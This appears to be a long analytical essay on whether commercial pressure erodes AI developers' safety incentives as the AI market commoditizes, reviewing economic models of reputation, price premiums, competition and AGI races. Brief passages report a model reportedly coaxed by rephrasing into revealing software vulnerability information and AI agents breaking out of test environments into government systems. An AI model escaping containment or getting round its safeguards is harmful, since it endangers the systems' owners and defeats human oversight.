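# Do the Safety Incentives of Early Deployers Survive When an AI Market Commoditizes?

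## What early deployers stand to lose, and what commoditization means

An early deployer is a firm among the first to put a new and risky technology into public use, under close public attention. Suppose one such firm sells only rides in driverless cars. Reporters write about the cars every day, city officials can withdraw the firm's permit, and its investors have paid for profits expected years later, which one fatal crash could wipe out. Fifteen years on, a fortieth company offers rides in cars with much the same sensors and software, from the same suppliers, at a slightly lower fare, and few of its passengers know its name. If one of its cars kills somebody, the press covers it for a day, and the owners may close the company and open another.

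The first firm in a market plainly has selfish reasons to be careful. People disagree about whether the fortieth firm has them too, and whether the first firm keeps them once it has thirty-nine rivals. The question is old for airlines, medicines and household electronics, but it has become pressing for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), where a price war began in mid-2026.

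### What a visible failure can cost

The first firm has what economists call a reputational incentive to be careful, because it would lose future sales, investment or permission after a visible failure. The more it has to lose, the stronger the incentive.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose reputation suffers because its AI chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. Such an agency stands to lose its price premium, the part of a price above the cost of careful production. Customers pay the premium because they trust the seller, so a seller who loses their trust also loses the premium, and perhaps the customers.

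Investors can leave too, but they may do so because a company is too cautious as well as because it is not cautious enough. When the AI developer Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The section on risks ran to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing of Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The newsletter The State of AI pointed out that Anthropic had talked about such dangers for years with little downside and some commercial benefit, whereas its managers are legally liable for the same statements in a prospectus. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, written for investors, lists the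 ways an AI failure could hurt shareholders: lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among corporate customers. But shareholders may also penalize a company for being careful. If the rival developer OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot first, analysts may judge Anthropic slow and "too safe" even if it made the right call, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Whether investors strengthen the reputational incentive therefore depends on whether they fear an AI failure more than they fear excessive caution.

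Early deployers can also lose skilled staff who chose them for their caution and stop believing in it. One Anthropic employee joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety and later resigned. In The State of AI's retelling of a newspaper interview, he described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. This is one person's view at second hand, but the worry seems to be wider. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, described pressure on both Anthropic and OpenAI from employees who reportedly feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

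Governments can take away permission to sell. In the robotaxi example, that permission is a city permit, but for an AI developer the threat is less predictable. In 2026 the US government issued an order against Fable, an Anthropic model, after researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, reportedly got the model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

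Finally, one firm's failure can hurt other firms by damaging their industry's collective reputation, the trust the public places in the industry as a whole. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) found large losses among toy makers that had recalled nothing during a wave of toy recalls in 2007, many of which were over lead paint. Those makers sold about 25% less that Christmas than in 2005, according to *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* (2009), a summary of an earlier version of the paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which came to light in 2015, cut the other German carmakers' annual sales by 34.6%. Buyers blamed Chinese-made toys and German cars as groups, and they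 may well treat AI the same way. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems have already damaged trust in AI generally.

When rivals absorb part of the loss from a firm's failure, the firm has less reason to prevent it than the industry as a whole would like. The NBER summary concludes that toy makers may have invested too little in safety for this reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the same kind of problem with the shared reputation of frontier AI developers, who would all gain if each protected it but would each prefer that the others pay. It suggests that insurers could address this, following the example of car insurers, who jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in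 a crash.

Some harm does not affect an industry's sales. An externality is harm or benefit that falls on people outside the sale and so does not enter the seller's accounts. If a driverless taxi injures a pedestrian, she cannot punish the firm by taking her business elsewhere, as a passenger could, because she was never its customer.

### Three parts of commoditization, and three pressures on safety

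Commoditization is the process by which rival products become near-substitutes, so buyers choose on price and margins fall. The number of sellers usually grows too. The word therefore covers near-identical products, falling margins and more sellers, which are easy to confuse because they typically happen together.

A little algebra separates them. Tsoy uses a standard model of competition in which $m$ firms each sell one product. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 measures how similar the products are, and $c$ is what one unit costs to supply, with the expected cost of accidents included. The unit of money is chosen so that a price of 1 would leave a product with no buyers at all. If every firm has the same costs, the margin on each unit works out to

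$$p - c = \frac{1-c}{2+\gamma(m-1)}.$$

The numerator is the most that any buyer would pay above cost. Two firms with almost identical products ($\gamma$ close to 1) each earn about a third of it per unit, ten such firms earn about an eleventh each, and forty earn about a forty-first each. If the forty firms' products compete only weakly, with $\gamma$ at 0.1, each firm earns about a sixth, nearly twice what each of the ten firms above earns. Additional sellers therefore reduce margins much less when products differ. The margin in this model does not depend on market size, so a market ten times larger yields ten times the profit.

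Age alone does not make a product a commodity. The toaster is a common example of a dull, interchangeable good, but *The Myth of Commoditization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that after more than a century of competition toaster makers still succeed by innovating and by designing for particular kinds of buyer. Price matters in this account, but it is not the main factor.

As a technology spreads, then, three pressures may bear on safety, and each works in its own way.

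If accidents rise in proportion to use, as Tsoy assumes, a firm that halves its accident rate while its service grows tenfold will have five times as many accidents. Its press coverage will get worse even though each ride is safer.

Thin margins leave a firm less money to spend on safety, and a smaller premium to lose.

Entrants, the firms that join a market after the early deployers, may have little experience and no reputation worth protecting, so the average level of care in the market can fall even if every older firm stays as careful as before.

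There is no reason to expect these on the same day. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, followed 33 products in the United States from their introduction up to 1991. The usual pattern was a fall in price, a rise in output, and a number of firms that first grew and then shrank. The timing varied enormously. Makers of electric shavers were most numerous five years after the product appeared, makers of freezers after ten, and makers of outboard motors after fifty-three. For freezers, the price trend that Agarwal fitted goes on falling for decades after the number of makers has peaked, so falling prices and new entrants can come apart almost completely. (These are prices, which may fall because costs do. They say little about margins.)

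Most studies cover only one of the three pressures. Comparing profitable airlines with struggling ones provides evidence about thin margins but not scale or entry, while comparing new airlines with old ones provides evidence about entry. Neither comparison would show what happens when all three pressures arrive within a year or two.

### Three views, and the questions that divide them

One view is that firms become less cautious as a market commoditizes. As margins shrink, a failure costs a firm less future profit, and as sellers multiply, buyers and reporters lose track of who did what. Economists' models of reputation formalize this argument. At worst, firms enter a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety because its rivals do, though all would prefer that none did.

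Others hold that competition keeps sellers careful, because a passenger frightened by one company's crash can switch to any of thirty-nine others. In models such as Tsoy's, accidents also cost the seller money through lost reputation or penalties, so a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and an advantage when firms compete on price.

The third view is that law, rather than reputation, made early deployers careful. On this view, the early robotaxi firm was careful because officials could revoke its permit and courts could award damages against it. If so, the number of sellers matters less than whether a minimum standard, a level of safety below which no seller may lawfully operate, constrains the fortieth company as much as the first.

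These views can be combined, but they disagree on some questions of fact, including whether early deployers stay cautious after their first years in public view. Those years have become shorter. In a study of 46 major product innovations, *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) found that the average time between a product's launch and the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. An early deployer may become one seller among many, or it may still keep a first-mover advantage (a lasting gain in customers or data from being first to sell). If it keeps that advantage, it also keeps the fame and premium that gave it reason to be careful.

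Thin margins can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to be safe. A firm short of money may put off repairs, but it may equally take more care because it knows a single bad week would put it out of business. The effect depends largely on what its owners would lose if it failed, which can be very little when the firm has few assets.

Buyers can't easily judge safety from their own experience when accidents are rare. If one ride in a million ends in a death, someone who takes ten rides a week would go about two thousand years, on average, before a fatal one. Buyers therefore have to rely on news reports, official statistics or the seller's word, and if none of these distinguishes careful firms from careless ones, careful firms can't charge more for being safer.

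Even when a failure is public, the seller may not bear the penalty. The victims may be outsiders, like the pedestrian. The damages may exceed what the firm owns, leaving a liability gap that it never pays for, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Or the blame may fall on the wrong company. Tsoy's model assumes that when an AI chatbot misbehaves, the business that deployed it suffers the loss and the developer of the underlying model does not, because it is hard to hold a developer responsible for what customers do with its model.

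Finally, frontier AI may not be enough like these other markets for their history to be a guide. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that a frontier model costs so much to train and so little to run that the market for the best models tends toward one or a few producers, with intense competition just behind them. They thought this concentration might help safety, since a dominant producer would bear more of the losses from its own accidents and feel less pressure to release early. Some of the competition behind the frontier comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Unlike a carmaker, the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it.

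### Why the question matters for AI in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the most widely backed statement of the problem for AI. Over 100 experts guided it, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. It makes no policy recommendations, but it classes the incentives of AI companies as a market failure.

Part of their argument is that many harms from AI are externalities, which fall on third parties. When somebody uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person who never consented, the price of the system doesn't reflect the harm to the victim. Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. A developer that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and Bengio and colleagues see the same trade-off between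 countries that regard AI as a strategic asset.

It is also unclear whether the law fills the gap. Victims can sue AI companies under existing law, but outsiders rarely know how a developer managed its risks, and responsibility is spread among the developer, the firms that build applications on its model, the businesses that deploy them and the users. Buyers also lack information, because developers keep to themselves much of what they know about safety problems in training and results on internal tests. Even with full disclosure, nobody could yet give a firm numerical assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular kind of harm, as mature safety-critical industries mostly can for their products. Many products are also built on the same few models, so a fault in one model can appear in every product built on it.

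Companies describe the competitive pressure themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company will not slow frontier development unilaterally and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Several leading developers have nonetheless voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how effective these will be in the long term.

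## The view that caution fades as margins shrink and sellers multiply

Economists made a version of this argument before commercial AI existed. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what would make a firm keep its promises about quality if no court or regulator could punish it. They assumed that the firm's managers want only money and that buyers can't judge the product until after they have paid for it. Buyers can punish a firm that cheats them only by no longer buying from it.

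Klein and Leffler made this punishment as harsh as they could. In their model, buyers tell each other everything at no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them in the next period, and it cannot return to the industry under a new name. Yet a firm that sells at cost still cheats every time, because it makes no profit on future sales and so loses nothing when they disappear, while cheating brings in a profit today. Buyers expect this, so they refuse to pay for anything better than the worst quality they can recognize before buying. The careful version of the product then disappears from the market, even if people would gladly have paid what it costs.

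A firm therefore stays careful only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than what it saves by cheating once. This requires a lasting price premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money" that buyers pay for good behavior.

Because the incentive comes from future profit, a firm's prospects matter as well as its current margin. A firm that expects its sales to grow will behave well for a smaller premium than a firm whose sales are flat. This may be part of why an early deployer is careful while it earns very little, and it suggests that the same firm will need fatter margins once its market stops growing. If a firm is going to close on a date that everyone knows, no premium is large enough. Buyers expect it to cheat on its last sale and won't pay extra then, which makes the sale before it the last one that matters, and the same reasoning runs all the way back to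 the present. (Klein and Leffler add that the date has to be known. A firm that will close some day, nobody knows when, can still have reason to be careful.)

### How large the premium must be

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out the size of the premium. Suppose each firm sells one unit per period and buyers judge it by the quality it delivered last time. Quality here means care. Let $c(q)$ be the cost of producing quality $q$, $c(q_0)$ the cost of the lowest quality anyone may sell, $p(q)$ the price a firm with a reputation for $q$ can charge, and $r$ the interest rate per period.

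A careful firm earns $p(q)-c(q)$ in this period and in every later one. At interest rate $r$, that stream is worth $(1+r)/r$ times a single period's profit. Now say that the firm cuts its care to the minimum. It still collects the full price this period, because buyers haven't found out yet, and afterwards it earns nothing. Staying careful pays if

$$\frac{1+r}{r}\,[p(q)-c(q)] \;\ge\; p(q)-c(q_0),$$

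which rearranges to $p(q) \ge c(q) + r[c(q)-c(q_0)]$. Below that price, firms cheat.

Entrants stop the price from rising any higher. Nobody has reason to trust a new firm, so it has to sell its first unit at $c(q_0)$ although it spends $c(q)$ on making it. From the next period on it earns the premium for good, and that is worth $[p(q)-c(q)]/r$. New firms keep arriving until the premium only just repays the initial loss, that is, until $p(q) \le c(q) + r[c(q)-c(q_0)]$. Both conditions can hold only if

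$$p(q) = c(q) + r\,[c(q)-c(q_0)].$$

The premium equals the interest rate times the saving from carelessness. (A stricter minimum standard makes that saving smaller, and so the premium that firms need.)

For example, suppose one unit costs 10 to produce carefully and 6 to produce carelessly, and $r$ is 5%. The price must then be at least $10 + 0.05 \times 4 = 10.20$ to keep the seller careful. The premium is only 0.20 because buyers notice every lapse by the next period.

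Shapiro's $r$ includes more than the interest rate. It rises if buyers find a defect late, since the firm then collects the full price for longer, or if they buy rarely, because each period is then longer. It also rises if they miss some defects altogether, which he thought likely for safety features, since these are hard to judge even after purchase. If buyers fail to notice a share $u$ of lapses, $r$ becomes $r/(1-u)$. Buyers who are slow to change their opinion of a seller have the same effect. Klein and Leffler add that the premium must also be higher if buyers forget the last failure, or if new buyers who never heard about it keep arriving.

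If a lapse goes unnoticed nine times in ten, $r$ becomes $0.05/(1-0.9)$, or 50%, and the price must be at least 12.00.

If competition holds the price at 10.50 and buyers notice every lapse at once, the firm stays careful, because a price of 10.20 would be enough for that. If buyers miss nine lapses in ten, carelessness is far more profitable. A careful firm earns 0.50 a unit, while a careless one earns 4.50 and can expect to continue for ten periods before buyers notice, so the present value of its profits is three times the careful firm's. At this price, buyers would have to catch at least four lapses in ten to keep the firm careful.

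The formula for margins that Tsoy uses gives a rough idea of how many sellers it takes to push the price down that far. If nobody would pay more than 20 for the product, and all the sellers offer the same thing, then $m$ sellers each earn a margin of $10/(m+1)$, and nineteen of them bring the price to 10.50. Tsoy and Shapiro did not build their models to fit together, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern is striking:

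| How buyers learn of a lapse | Lowest price that keeps a firm careful | Most sellers before carelessness pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always, by the next period | 10.20 | 49 |
| Half the time | 10.40 | 24 |
| One time in ten | 12.00 | 4 |
| Always, but twelve periods later | 13.18 | 2 |

A market can sustain 49 careful sellers if buyers learn of every lapse at once, but only four if buyers miss nine lapses in ten. Thin margins are therefore dangerous mainly where failures are hard to see, and the number of sellers alone is a poor guide to how careful they will be.

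### Whether buyers keep the premium alive

The premium survives competition in Klein and Leffler's model and in Shapiro's. The price stays at the 12.00 that firms need, however many enter, because buyers know what care costs and do not believe anyone who promises it for 10.50. Firms compete away their profits in other ways. Klein and Leffler expect them to spend the money on things they could not resell after a scandal, such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Specialized machinery can serve the same purpose, and a firm that has sunk a lot of money into it needs a smaller premium.

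Anyone who thinks that caution fades as sellers multiply therefore has to explain why buyers let the price fall. One explanation is that buyers don't know the sellers' costs. A passenger offered a cheap ride in a driverless car can't tell whether the company is efficient or has stopped inspecting its sensors. Klein and Leffler accept that buyers are usually uncertain about costs, but think conspicuous spending reassures them, since a firm that has spent heavily on its name must be counting on future sales. Such spending may reassure buyers of a famous brand, but it does less for a buyer choosing among forty small companies.

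*Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) gives a more damaging answer, which holds even if buyers know everything about costs and past quality. If one firm in the earlier market, where the price is 10.20 and buyers notice every lapse, offers its product at 10.05 for a single period, buyers have no reason to be suspicious. Carelessness would save the firm 4 per unit, whatever it charges. The firm would lose the 0.20 it expects to earn on every later sale to the same buyer, which at 5% interest is also worth 4. The discount changes neither number, so the cheaper product is as safe as the full-priced one, and sensible buyers take the offer.

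The firm gains as well. If it has 100 customers, the discount costs it 15, and it comes out ahead if just four new customers stay after the price goes back up. But its rivals have the same incentive, and once they all discount every period, they lose the future 0.20 that kept them careful. Kranton proves that if price cuts win enough lasting customers, and do not make a firm's sales more erratic, there is no stable outcome in which firms keep producing high quality.

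Erratic sales matter because a firm is most tempted to cheat when it has an unusual rush of customers. Kranton's version of the price formula multiplies the premium by the ratio of the most customers a firm might get in one period to its average number. Loyal buyers keep this ratio close to one, but it can be high if buyers choose at random among sellers who charge the same price. A firm whose best period brings three times its average business needs a price of 10.60 instead of 10.20. Commoditization tends to make buyers less loyal, in which case it raises the margin firms need to stay careful while lowering the margin they get.

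Whether the premium survives thus depends on how buyers interpret a discount. Shapiro assumed that they avoid any entrant who charges less than the quality-assuring price because they expect poor quality. Kranton points out that he conceded in the published version of his paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), that such expectations are "not fully rational", since the entrants turn out better than buyers expect. In Kranton's model, buyers are rational and accept the discount, which ruins the market. Real buyers probably do some of both, as many people would hesitate over a half-price heart operation but not over a half-price phone charger.

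Kranton also assumes that firms can't punish each other for cutting prices. If they can, the premium may survive, so she takes seriously some arrangements that economists usually dislike. Medieval craft guilds set quality standards (German butchers' guilds forbade members to pump water into a carcass to add weight), but they also limited working hours, apprentices and entry to the trade. In the 1970s the US National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978, holding that only effects on competition counted.

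The guilds' claims are weak evidence because their rules also raised their members' incomes. Kranton calls the modern research sparse, and its findings are mixed. Advertising by American optometrists lowered both the price and the quality of their services, and quality fell when some British health services were put out to competitive bidding. But competition in routine legal services in Britain lowered prices and made customers more satisfied.

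Among the arguments for this view, Kranton's bears most directly on commoditization, because it depends on near-identical sellers competing for buyers by cutting prices. Like the older models, it is limited by its assumption that the buyer is always the person harmed and always cares about the harm. When outsiders are harmed instead, even a large premium may give the firm little reason to be careful.

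### Entrants with less to lose

Being unknown hurts an entrant in Shapiro's model but helps one in the AI market that Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) describe in *Safety vs. Performance*.

Jagadeesan and colleagues model an incumbent and an entrant that each train an AI model on their own data. Each company decides how much of its data to label for performance and how much for safety, and the two goals partly conflict. A company suffers reputational damage if its AI model's safety violations exceed a limit, which is stricter for the incumbent. They then calculate how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance.

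If the entrant faces no safety limit, it needs only a finite amount of data to compete, even when the incumbent has an infinite amount. The incumbent has to devote part of its training to safety, which lowers its performance, and more data can't make up the loss. Against an incumbent with little data, the entrant needs roughly as much data as the incumbent has. Against a larger incumbent, the entrant's requirement grows more slowly than the incumbent's data. With a figure estimated from real language models, an incumbent that collects ten times as much data raises the entrant's requirement by a factor of less than six, and beyond a certain size extra data doesn't raise it at all. The more safety the incumbent has to provide, the less data the entrant needs, which makes it easier for less cautious rivals to enter the market.

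Jagadeesan and colleagues, who study whether new companies can break into a concentrated market, assume rather than derive that an entrant can get away with less safety. They reason that rules on AI tend to apply to companies that train their models with a lot of computing power, and that the public finds more faults in a model with many users. Both reasons are plausible, but neither lasts if the entrant succeeds, because it will then have many users and perhaps a lot of computing power. Their economic model has only one round, so it can't show this change. It fits a market with a steady supply of careless newcomers better than one in which every company gradually becomes careless.

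The model also has no prices, and its buyers look only at performance, so it covers the effect of new entrants but not of thin margins. It relies on a conflict between safety and performance. The entrant's advantage shrinks as that conflict weakens, and a safer AI model may be a better one for some customers.

### More firms in a race for a prize

Arguments about advanced AI often reach the same conclusion, that more firms means less caution, without mentioning a price premium. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

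With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If the industry's total money, chips and researchers are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed, which makes AGI more dangerous if it arrives.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the danger is so great that each firm goes from expecting a net gain from AGI to expecting a net loss, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would strike a firm whether it took part or not, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result and calls this situation the "suicide region".

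Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, firms also spend the extra resources on safety and the risk of catastrophe falls, while above it the risk rises. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, whereas the usual advice is to encourage competition.

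In the race model, buyers do not discipline careless firms. A larger future profit makes every firm hurry because the winner gets it, whereas in Shapiro's model it makes a firm more careful because carelessness would forfeit it. A commoditized market offers little reward for being first, so the race model describes it poorly, even though both involve many firms.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI developers that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Each has two reasons to move too fast. It bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, the developers spend half of their computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize no longer depends on speed, they cut that share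 to 0.33% and the chance falls to 12%. A rule that bound all three equally would lower it to 6%.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would spend half their computing power on research. The results also depend on the order of the steps. If each developer first has to take into account the full danger its speed creates, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33% with the prize still in place. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule.

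Adding developers makes the race worse in Gan's main case. Each developer spends 11% of its computing power on research when there are two, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the model's ceiling, when there are four. But this assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same as developers join, so each is responsible for a smaller share. If each new developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the prize gives the strongest incentive to race when there are three developers, and each may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more developers could cause an accident.

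Gan's most relevant result for commoditization is that if every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This is about as close as a race can come to a commodity market, and it makes the developers more cautious. Gan lists several reasons why real openness falls short: companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out what customers pay, so it can't show whether a price war on today's products would make developers neglect safety.

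The arguments from thin margins and from racing therefore depend on different facts. The thin-margins argument is strongest if no firm has a lasting advantage, because the premium a firm earns is then small. The racing argument is strongest if being first brings an advantage worth large risks. Both could apply to AI if a few leaders race for a prize while the companies behind them sell similar models at low margins, much as Vipra and Korinek expected. But the leaders may have just as much to gain from winning when the price of last year's models falls, and their customers may keep paying for care even if the race is fierce.

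Racing models also disagree about how the number of competitors affects caution. According to the literature review in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a static game, so their firms can't watch each other's progress over time and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms that can do so slow down together if the danger they share is high enough. Polborn (2025) reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finding that rivals are most reckless when there are two of them and that adding more makes all of them more careful.

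## The view that competition keeps sellers careful

A passenger frightened by a crash can switch to another firm only if there is one. If a single firm runs all the driverless taxis in town, she may blame the crash on bad luck and ride with the same firm the next day.

In *Reputation and Competition* (2002), Hörner models a market where some firms are always careless and others can choose to take care. Taking care costs more and makes a good result more likely, but doesn't guarantee it. Customers see the results but not whether a firm took care.

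Hörner uses an argument from the economist Bengt Holmström to show that a monopolist cannot stay careful for ever under these conditions. If it tried, a long run of good results would convince its customers that it was one of the careful firms, and they would then blame any failure on luck. Failures would no longer hurt it, so it would stop taking care.

When firms compete, a customer cares only whether her firm is as good as the others. One failure barely lowers her opinion of a firm with a long clean record, but she will still leave if a rival with a spotless record charges the same price and switching is free. Hörner proves that when all firms charge the same price and the careful ones stay careful, the only firms still trading are those that have never had a bad result. Customers don't need to know the rivals' histories, since a firm that has kept its customers can't have disappointed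 them. In an earlier version, *Reputation and competition*, Hörner (1999) calls the threat of losing customers the stick and the chance of winning a failed rival's customers the carrot. His example is restaurants, where the best ones keep trying although nobody doubts their quality.

As in Shapiro's model, new firms sell below cost at first, but here prices rise gradually as their clean records lengthen. In the basic model the premium settles at

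$$r\,s\,\frac{g}{g-b},$$

where $r$ is the interest rate, $s$ is what a firm saves by being careless, and $g$ and $b$ are the chances of a good result with and without care. Without the fraction, this is Shapiro's formula.

The fraction matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose, as before, that a careful unit costs 10, a careless one costs 6, and the interest rate is 5%. If careful firms never fail and careless ones always do, the price is 10.20. If careful firms fail once in a thousand periods and careless ones once in a hundred, it is 32.20. Few customers would pay that, and if they won't, firms have no reason to take care. Competition therefore prevents frequent failures much better than rare ones. Hörner accepts that competition alone is unlikely to make a difference where customers know little and firms have only limited and costly control over quality.

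The argument that competition keeps sellers careful breaks down if switching takes any money or effort, because a failure eventually changes a customer's opinion of a long-trusted firm too little to make leaving worthwhile. Commoditization helps the argument here, since near-identical products are usually easy to switch between. But careful firms can also be driven out by bad luck, and a fixed share of them has to close in every period, even when hardly any careless ones are left.

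The weakest assumption in Hörner's model is that buyers treat any price cut as proof of carelessness. This stops firms from undercutting each other until the premium is gone, as they do in Kranton's model. Real buyers have less reason to suspect carelessness when a product gets cheaper every year because its costs are falling.

### When more rivals help and when they hurt

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, assumes instead that buyers learn nothing about quality from what a firm charges or how much it sells. He finds that competition can then work in either direction. A firm keeps its promise of high quality if

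$$\text{gain from cheating now} \;\le\; \text{value of a good name} - \text{value of a bad name},$$

where each value is the discounted profit the firm can expect with that name. More competition lowers both values. It makes promises easier to keep if it hurts a disgraced firm more than a trusted one, and harder if it hurts the trusted firm more.

In one example, the good product is only slightly better than the bad one (0.80 against 0.77 on Bar-Isaac's scale) and slightly more expensive to make. With one or two rivals, the firm cheats, because it could still sell plenty of the worse product after customers found out. With three to about two dozen rivals, it keeps its promise, because it would now lose too much business if it got a bad reputation. With more than that, it cheats again, because the amount it saves on each unit by cheating stays the same while its profit on each unit shrinks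 until its reputation isn't worth protecting.

Making the products more alike can have an even less regular effect. In another example, with five rivals, the firm keeps its promise when the products are unrelated, breaks it when they are somewhat similar, keeps it when they are more similar, and breaks it again when they are more similar still. A firm may even gain by inviting a competitor in. Bar-Isaac describes a firm that customers can trust when it has four rivals but not when it has three, and that earns more with four.

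In these examples only one firm chooses its quality, but Bar-Isaac finds similar patterns when all firms do and good work brings a small extra reward, such as pride. Competition is thus most likely to encourage care when a market goes from one seller to several. In his main model, the promise always fails when there are enough sellers, and commoditization pushes a market in that direction.

### Businesses that buy AI and compete with each other

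Tsoy models a single developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as the travel agencies with chatbots. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each firm separately over the fee. Each firm can then add safety training for its own chatbot, and finally the firms compete for customers. Because accidents cost the firms money, a safer chatbot helps a firm take business from its rivals.

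Because of this last effect, the firms spend more on safety than they would if they acted together to maximize the industry's profit, since a customer taken from a rival is a gain to the firm but not to the industry. If the firms' products are close substitutes ($\gamma = 0.9$), Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm that makes its chatbot slightly safer gains 1.8 times as much as the whole industry does when there are two firms, and 8.4 times as much when there are ten.

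Competing firms spend more on safety than they would as a cartel, but adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. Going from two firms to ten cuts each firm's gain from a safer chatbot by 62%, because each sells less and at a thinner margin. Each of the ten therefore spends less on safety than each of the two did. With ten firms, the gain also falls by two-thirds as their products go from unrelated to near-identical.

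The developer, by contrast, spends more on safety as the number of firms grows, because its training improves all their chatbots at once. With enough firms, it may do so much safety training that they do none of their own. Total safety training per chatbot may therefore fall at first as firms join the market, then rise. But the developer may still do too little, because it bargains with each firm separately and captures only part of what a safer model is worth to them. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but separate bargaining prevents this.

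Tsoy also sketches what happens when the AI model itself has competitors. Rival developers and open-weight models give each firm a better alternative, which lowers the fees it pays. They don't change how much the developer spends on safety, because a safer model still raises the fee by as much as before. This suggests that safety can survive a price war between developers, but only if changing developers is costly, for example because a firm has built its software around one model. Otherwise the developers undercut each other until none earns anything from its customers, and they leave the market. Firms that switch to an open-weight model also generally end up with less safety training, since no developer adds any for them.

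The model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice or offensive language, which more training data can reduce. It leaves out catastrophes, which would harm many people who had bought nothing from these firms. It also assumes that the developer escapes the blame for accidents. If part of the firms' losses moved to the developer, it would charge them higher fees to make up for it, and safety spending would stay the same. If the developer bore new losses on top of theirs, spending would rise, provided that training could prevent most of the accidents. A more basic problem is that the model compares the firms' safety spending with that of a profit-maximizing cartel, and firms that spend more than the cartel may still spend too little to protect the public.

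### A smaller head start and less haste

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when developers release a system, which matters as much as what they spend on it. Their model has two periods and two developers, each with a system that may be unsafe. If a developer launches in the first period, everyone learns whether its system is safe. If it is unsafe, it does harm, and the developer pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. A developer that waits can test its system privately and launch in the second period. The test may miss a danger but never flags a safe system as unsafe. If only one developer launches early and its system is safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other launches.

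Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe launch costs a developer as much as a safe one would earn it in a period without competition. Call that amount 1. An untested launch then loses 0.10 on average (0.45 minus 0.55). If tests are perfect and the two periods count equally, the developers would earn most by both waiting. Each may nonetheless launch early to get the larger share, and whether it does depends on how much an early launcher keeps and how closely the risks of the two systems are related:

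| Risks of the two systems | Both launch early if the early launcher keeps more than | Both wait if it keeps less than |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 99% of the market | 75% |
| Partly related (correlation of 0.5) | 81% | 65% |
| Identical | 72% | 61% |

Between the two percentages in each row, a developer launches early only if it expects the other developer to do the same. Choi and colleagues attribute this to fear of missing out.

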